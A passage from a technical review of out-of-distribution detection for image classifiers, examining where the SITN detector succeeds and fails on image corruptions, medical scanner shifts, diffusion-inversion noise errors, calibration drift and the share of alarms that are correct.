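| Glass blur | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Speckle noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Spatter | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Impulse noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
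| Average | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

SITN has the best average and never falls below 0.60, while every other method drops below 0.5 at least once. Its advantage is largest on pixelation, JPEG compression, motion blur and spatter. But DoSE beats it on seven of the 19 corruptions, including reduced contrast and Gaussian noise. The plain likelihood also beats SITN on Gaussian noise. On reduced contrast, SITN scores the clean photograph higher than the corrupted one in about 40% of random pairs.

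Pooling the severities hides how strong a corruption must be before SITN detects it. With equal numbers of images at each level, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs at the five levels. The 0.60 for contrast could therefore come from 0.60 at every level, or from 0.50 (chance) at the three mildest levels, 0.60 at the fourth and 0.90 at the worst. In the second case, SITN would catch a badly faulty camera but miss a slightly faulty one.

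Other detectors show some evidence of such a pattern. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tests methods that compute a score from a trained classifier's outputs or features. On altered versions of ImageNet, these methods performed close to chance when the changes in appearance were small and improved as the changes grew.

Corrupting an OOD image can make it harder to detect. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) applied 22 corruptions to images that were already OOD, which was expected to make them easier to recognise. For a detector that measures distance in a classifier's feature space, blurring and geometric changes instead raised the error rate about fivefold on two of the image collections, though they lowered it modestly on two others.

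### Possible reasons for the pattern

Bomatter and colleagues don't explain why the Anderson–Darling statistic responds more to brightness and the power spectrum more to pixelation and motion blur, so the explanations here are hypotheses.

Brightening an image might shift all its latent values slightly in the same direction. Adding 0.05 to each of the 3,072 values in an exact flow's latent vector would raise the Anderson–Darling statistic to about 4.7 on average, which fewer than 1% of noise vectors reach. The coefficient of variation would average about 1.01, well within its normal range, because a constant shift affects a single frequency. Pixelation should have the opposite effect, because the edges of its single-coloured squares repeat at regular intervals and concentrate power in a few frequencies. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and might leave a similar pattern.

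Reduced contrast may be hard to detect because it mostly changes scale. For Gaussian data, an exact flow is a linear map, so halving an image's deviations from the average image also halves its latent values. The power-spectrum statistic ignores scale, so only the Anderson–Darling statistic can detect the change. It would do so easily if the latent values of ID images reliably had a standard deviation of 1. But if the flow is inexact and many ordinary low-contrast photographs also have narrow latent distributions, the calibration treats narrow distributions as normal. The same explanation may apply to fog, which also lowers contrast.

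The blur results are harder to explain. Motion blur and Gaussian blur both remove fine detail and should both make the spectrum uneven, but SITN scored 0.90 on motion blur and 0.75 on Gaussian blur.

The likelihood's failures on blur and reduced contrast are consistent with its dependence on local pixel prediction. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the PixelCNNs on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, found further evidence of this dependence with a second model that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. This local model used only 0.13 more bits per dimension than the full model on CIFAR-10 test images, and the two models used the same number on SVHN.

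### Harmful shifts in medical images

A missed corruption matters most when the downstream model also fails on it. Bomatter and colleagues didn't measure a classifier's accuracy on the corrupted images, so we can't tell how harmful SITN's misses on contrast and fog would be. Recent medical studies measure both how well corruptions are detected and how much they hurt the downstream model's performance, but they use other detectors.

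*CURE-OOD* (2026) tests models that predict patients' survival from CT scans. Its OOD scans were acquired with a different pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or X-ray tube current. The survival predictions were generally less accurate on these scans, though the loss was modest for overall survival. Four standard detectors had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.49, which means that on average they rated the OOD scans as slightly more normal than the familiar ones and would give an operator little warning of the loss in accuracy.

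Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial products. In the main experiment, they trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on images without ink marks, then used images with ink marks in various colours as the OOD data. Most detectors were better at detecting red ink, which is similar in colour to a lesion, than ink in less similar colours, although one would expect the reverse. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance in the classifier's feature space, had an AUROC 31.5% higher on red ink than on black. RealNVP also did significantly worse on colours unlike a lesion.

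The classifier's accuracy fell on images with the ink colours that were harder to detect, by 20 percentage points for purple and 9 points for black. Across the four ink colours, the correlation between the drop in accuracy and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 0.39, and it is very uncertain with so few colours.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that detection depends on which image features the classifier relies on. To test this, they added small squares to chest X-rays. With normal training images, in which the heart is bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares were easier to detect. But this can't directly explain RealNVP's result, because RealNVP is separate from the classifier.

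Anthony and colleagues also found that differences in ink colour tend to lie along feature directions in which the training images already vary widely. The Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation by the variance of the training images in that direction, so a deviation of 3 adds 36 to the squared distance if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1 if it is 3. When they removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap between colours narrowed for several detectors.

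The same could happen in a flow's latent space, since a flow trained on Gaussian data also divides deviations by the normal spread. This may also explain why SITN is weak on contrast, which varies widely among ordinary photographs.

### Shifts that do no harm

A detector measures how different an input is, which need not match how badly the downstream model handles it. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, measured both on tissue images from five hospitals. They tested PathGen-CLIP with its parameters fixed. This model classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner.

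They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and compared them with the reference images. The shift scores in the table are multiples of the variation between batches from the reference hospitals. The change in AUC is for the tumour classifier, not a detector.

| New hospital's scanner | Shift by Mahalanobis distance | Shift by two other distances | Change in the classifier's AUC |
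|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu | about 130 times normal | about 25 times normal | −0.23 to −0.25 |
| Philips | about 270 times normal | about 25 times normal | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The Philips images were about twice as far from the reference images as the Hamamatsu images were, measured by Mahalanobis distance, yet the diagnostic classifier did slightly better on the Philips images than on the reference images. A simple classifier could also readily distinguish both new hospitals' images from the reference images. Flagging either set as OOD would be correct under the formal definition, but only the Hamamatsu flag would indicate worse diagnoses.

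Guan and Zhou therefore propose monitoring the classifier's confidence as well. Their index is twice the average distance between the predicted tumour probability and 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 on the Hamamatsu batches and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 on the Philips batches, so it separated the harmful shift from the harmless one without labels. The evidence is limited because the 20 batches from each hospital share a scanner and amount to little more than one case. The index would fail if the classifier became confidently wrong.

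*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises OOD benchmarks for the same mismatch. They test whether a score predicts an outlier label defined independently of the classifier, although the stated purpose is usually to catch the classifier's errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) adds that researchers still mostly evaluate novelty and correctness separately. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at predicting errors.

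*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) describes a more direct test. It applies 19 corruptions at five severities to make 95 datasets, then checks how well each dataset's average OOD score predicts the classifier's error rate on it. Running SITN and a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-10-C would show whether SITN misses mainly the corruptions that barely affect the classifier's accuracy.

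Benchmarks also differ on whether a change in appearance makes an input OOD. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes full-spectrum tests, which count such changes as ID, and a version of the detector ASH did best there among the score-enhancing methods. In *CURE-OOD*, where altered scans count as OOD, ASH averaged only 0.42. The data and models differ, but insensitivity to appearance would help a detector in the full-spectrum tests and hurt it on the scans.

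Some changes that are harmless for nearly every purpose still produce large OOD scores. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training images, and detectors often use its reconstruction error as an OOD score. Salehi and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift is enough to make this error high, even if the autoencoder otherwise reconstructs normal images perfectly. In a pattern of alternating black and white pixels, the shift changes every value, although a person would see the same pattern.

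### Plain backgrounds in ordinary photographs

SITN also flags some ID images because the flow handles them badly. Patches of constant background stay visible in the latent vectors and raise the Anderson–Darling statistic for CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues think the network's U-Net architecture is probably the cause.

Research on image editing suggests that the numerical method may also contribute. To edit an image, a program can run a diffusion model backwards to recover the noise that would generate it, change the text description, and generate the image again. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) tested the accuracy of the recovered noise in *There and Back Again* by generating images from known noise, inverting them, and comparing the recovered noise with the original.

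The table gives results for three of their models. Each correlation figure is the average of the 20 strongest correlations within patches of 8 by 8 positions, so even pure noise scores above zero. The standard deviation of true noise is 1.

| Model and training data | Correlation in the original noise | Correlation in the recovered noise | Standard deviation, plain areas | Standard deviation, other areas |
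|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.039 | 0.382 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| U-Net, ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The recovered noise was too correlated and its variance was too low, especially in plain areas, where neighbouring pixels were nearly equal. The transformer had the same problem, so it isn't limited to U-Nets. Staniszewski and colleagues also tested FLUX.1, a flow-matching model. Inversion raised the correlation in its noise from 0.14 to 0.27 but reduced the variance in plain areas only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.94.

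The models generated these images, so an exact inversion would have returned the original noise. The errors must therefore come from the inversion procedure, not from a poor fit to real photographs. Each backward step requires the network's prediction at a point the procedure has not yet reached, so the procedure uses the prediction at the current point instead. In plain areas, most of the resulting error arose in the first 10% of the steps.

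Smaller steps helped but did not remove the problem. For the 64-pixel ImageNet model, the correlation fell from 0.416 with 10 steps to 0.133 with 100 and 0.095 with 1,000, still more than twice that of true noise. On another model, a more accurate solver reduced the correlation from 0.16 to 0.09, close to the 0.08 of true noise.

Bomatter and colleagues used an adaptive solver, which adjusts its steps to control the error, so numerical error should matter less for SITN. They also tested real photographs, on which the flow may be inaccurate. Running SITN on images generated by their flow would help separate these two causes. A poor fit to real photographs would be the likelier cause if the patches disappeared, and solver error if they persisted.

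Staniszewski and colleagues removed most of the correlation by replacing the first 2% to 4% of the backward steps with random noise. This suits image editing, but it might weaken a detector, because the noise could also hide the patterns that distinguish OOD images. The same image would get a different score each time it was tested.

### When the ID data change

Calibrating the detector on held-out ID images keeps the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level, but the false alarms may fall mainly on one kind of image. Suppose 10% of ID photographs have plain backgrounds, and the detector flags 32% of those and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is then

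$$0.10\times0.32+0.90\times0.02=0.05.$$

If users later submit mostly product photographs, and 80% of images have plain backgrounds, the rate rises to 26%, even though the detector and the photographs within each type are the same as before. The calibration theorem doesn't cover such a change in the mix of ID images.

Changes in appearance can have the same effect. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes tests in which altered images still count as ID. The alterations spread out the ID scores and moved some closer to the OOD scores. If the scores follow a Gaussian and their standard deviation grows by half while the mean stays the same, a threshold that used to flag 5% of ID images flags about 13.6%.

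An operator can't tell from the alarm rate alone why alarms have become more frequent. Suppose the detector normally flags 5% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs. If OOD inputs grow from 1% to 20% of the total, it flags 14% of all inputs. It also flags 14% if OOD inputs stay at 1% but the false-positive rate rises to 13.6%. The first case calls for investigating the OOD inputs and the second for recalibrating the detector, so someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged inputs to tell which has happened.

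If a hospital recalibrates the detector on images from a new scanner, the detector will then accept most images from that scanner. This would remove needless alarms for a scanner like the Philips one in Guan and Zhou's study, but it would suppress a useful warning for one like the Hamamatsu.

### How many alarms are correct

Even without drift, most alarms are false when OOD inputs are rare. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) represents the inputs a system receives as a mixture, with a share $\pi_{\mathrm{in}}$ from the ID distribution and the rest OOD. If a detector flags a share $f$ of ID inputs and a share $d$ of OOD inputs, the share of its alarms that are correct is

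$$\frac{(1-\pi_{\mathrm{in}})\,d}{(1-\pi_{\mathrm{in}})\,d+\pi_{\mathrm{in}}\,f}.$$

In the earlier example, 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the false-positive rate is 5%. If the detector caught only half of the OOD inputs instead of 90%, it would raise 50 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If drift also raised the false-positive rate to 13.6%, that share would fall below 4%.

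Lowering the false-positive rate helps more. At the same detection rate, half the alarms would be correct if the false-positive rate were about 0.5%, and 90% would be correct if it were about 0.06%. Ties at SITN's maximum score keep it from reaching 0.06% with 2,500 images in its second calibration set. A stricter threshold would usually lower the detection rate as well.

These figures count an alarm as correct whenever the input is OOD, even if the downstream model handles it well. If half of the 50 detected inputs came from a harmless shift, fewer than 5% of all alarms would concern harmful OOD inputs. Some false alarms may still be useful, because an alarm on a misclassified ID image could prevent an error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared several detectors on CIFAR-10, and all of them had more trouble separating OOD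 images from misclassified ID images than from correctly classified ones. SITN may offer less of this benefit, because it doesn't use the classifier, and a plain background doesn't necessarily make an object harder to recognise.
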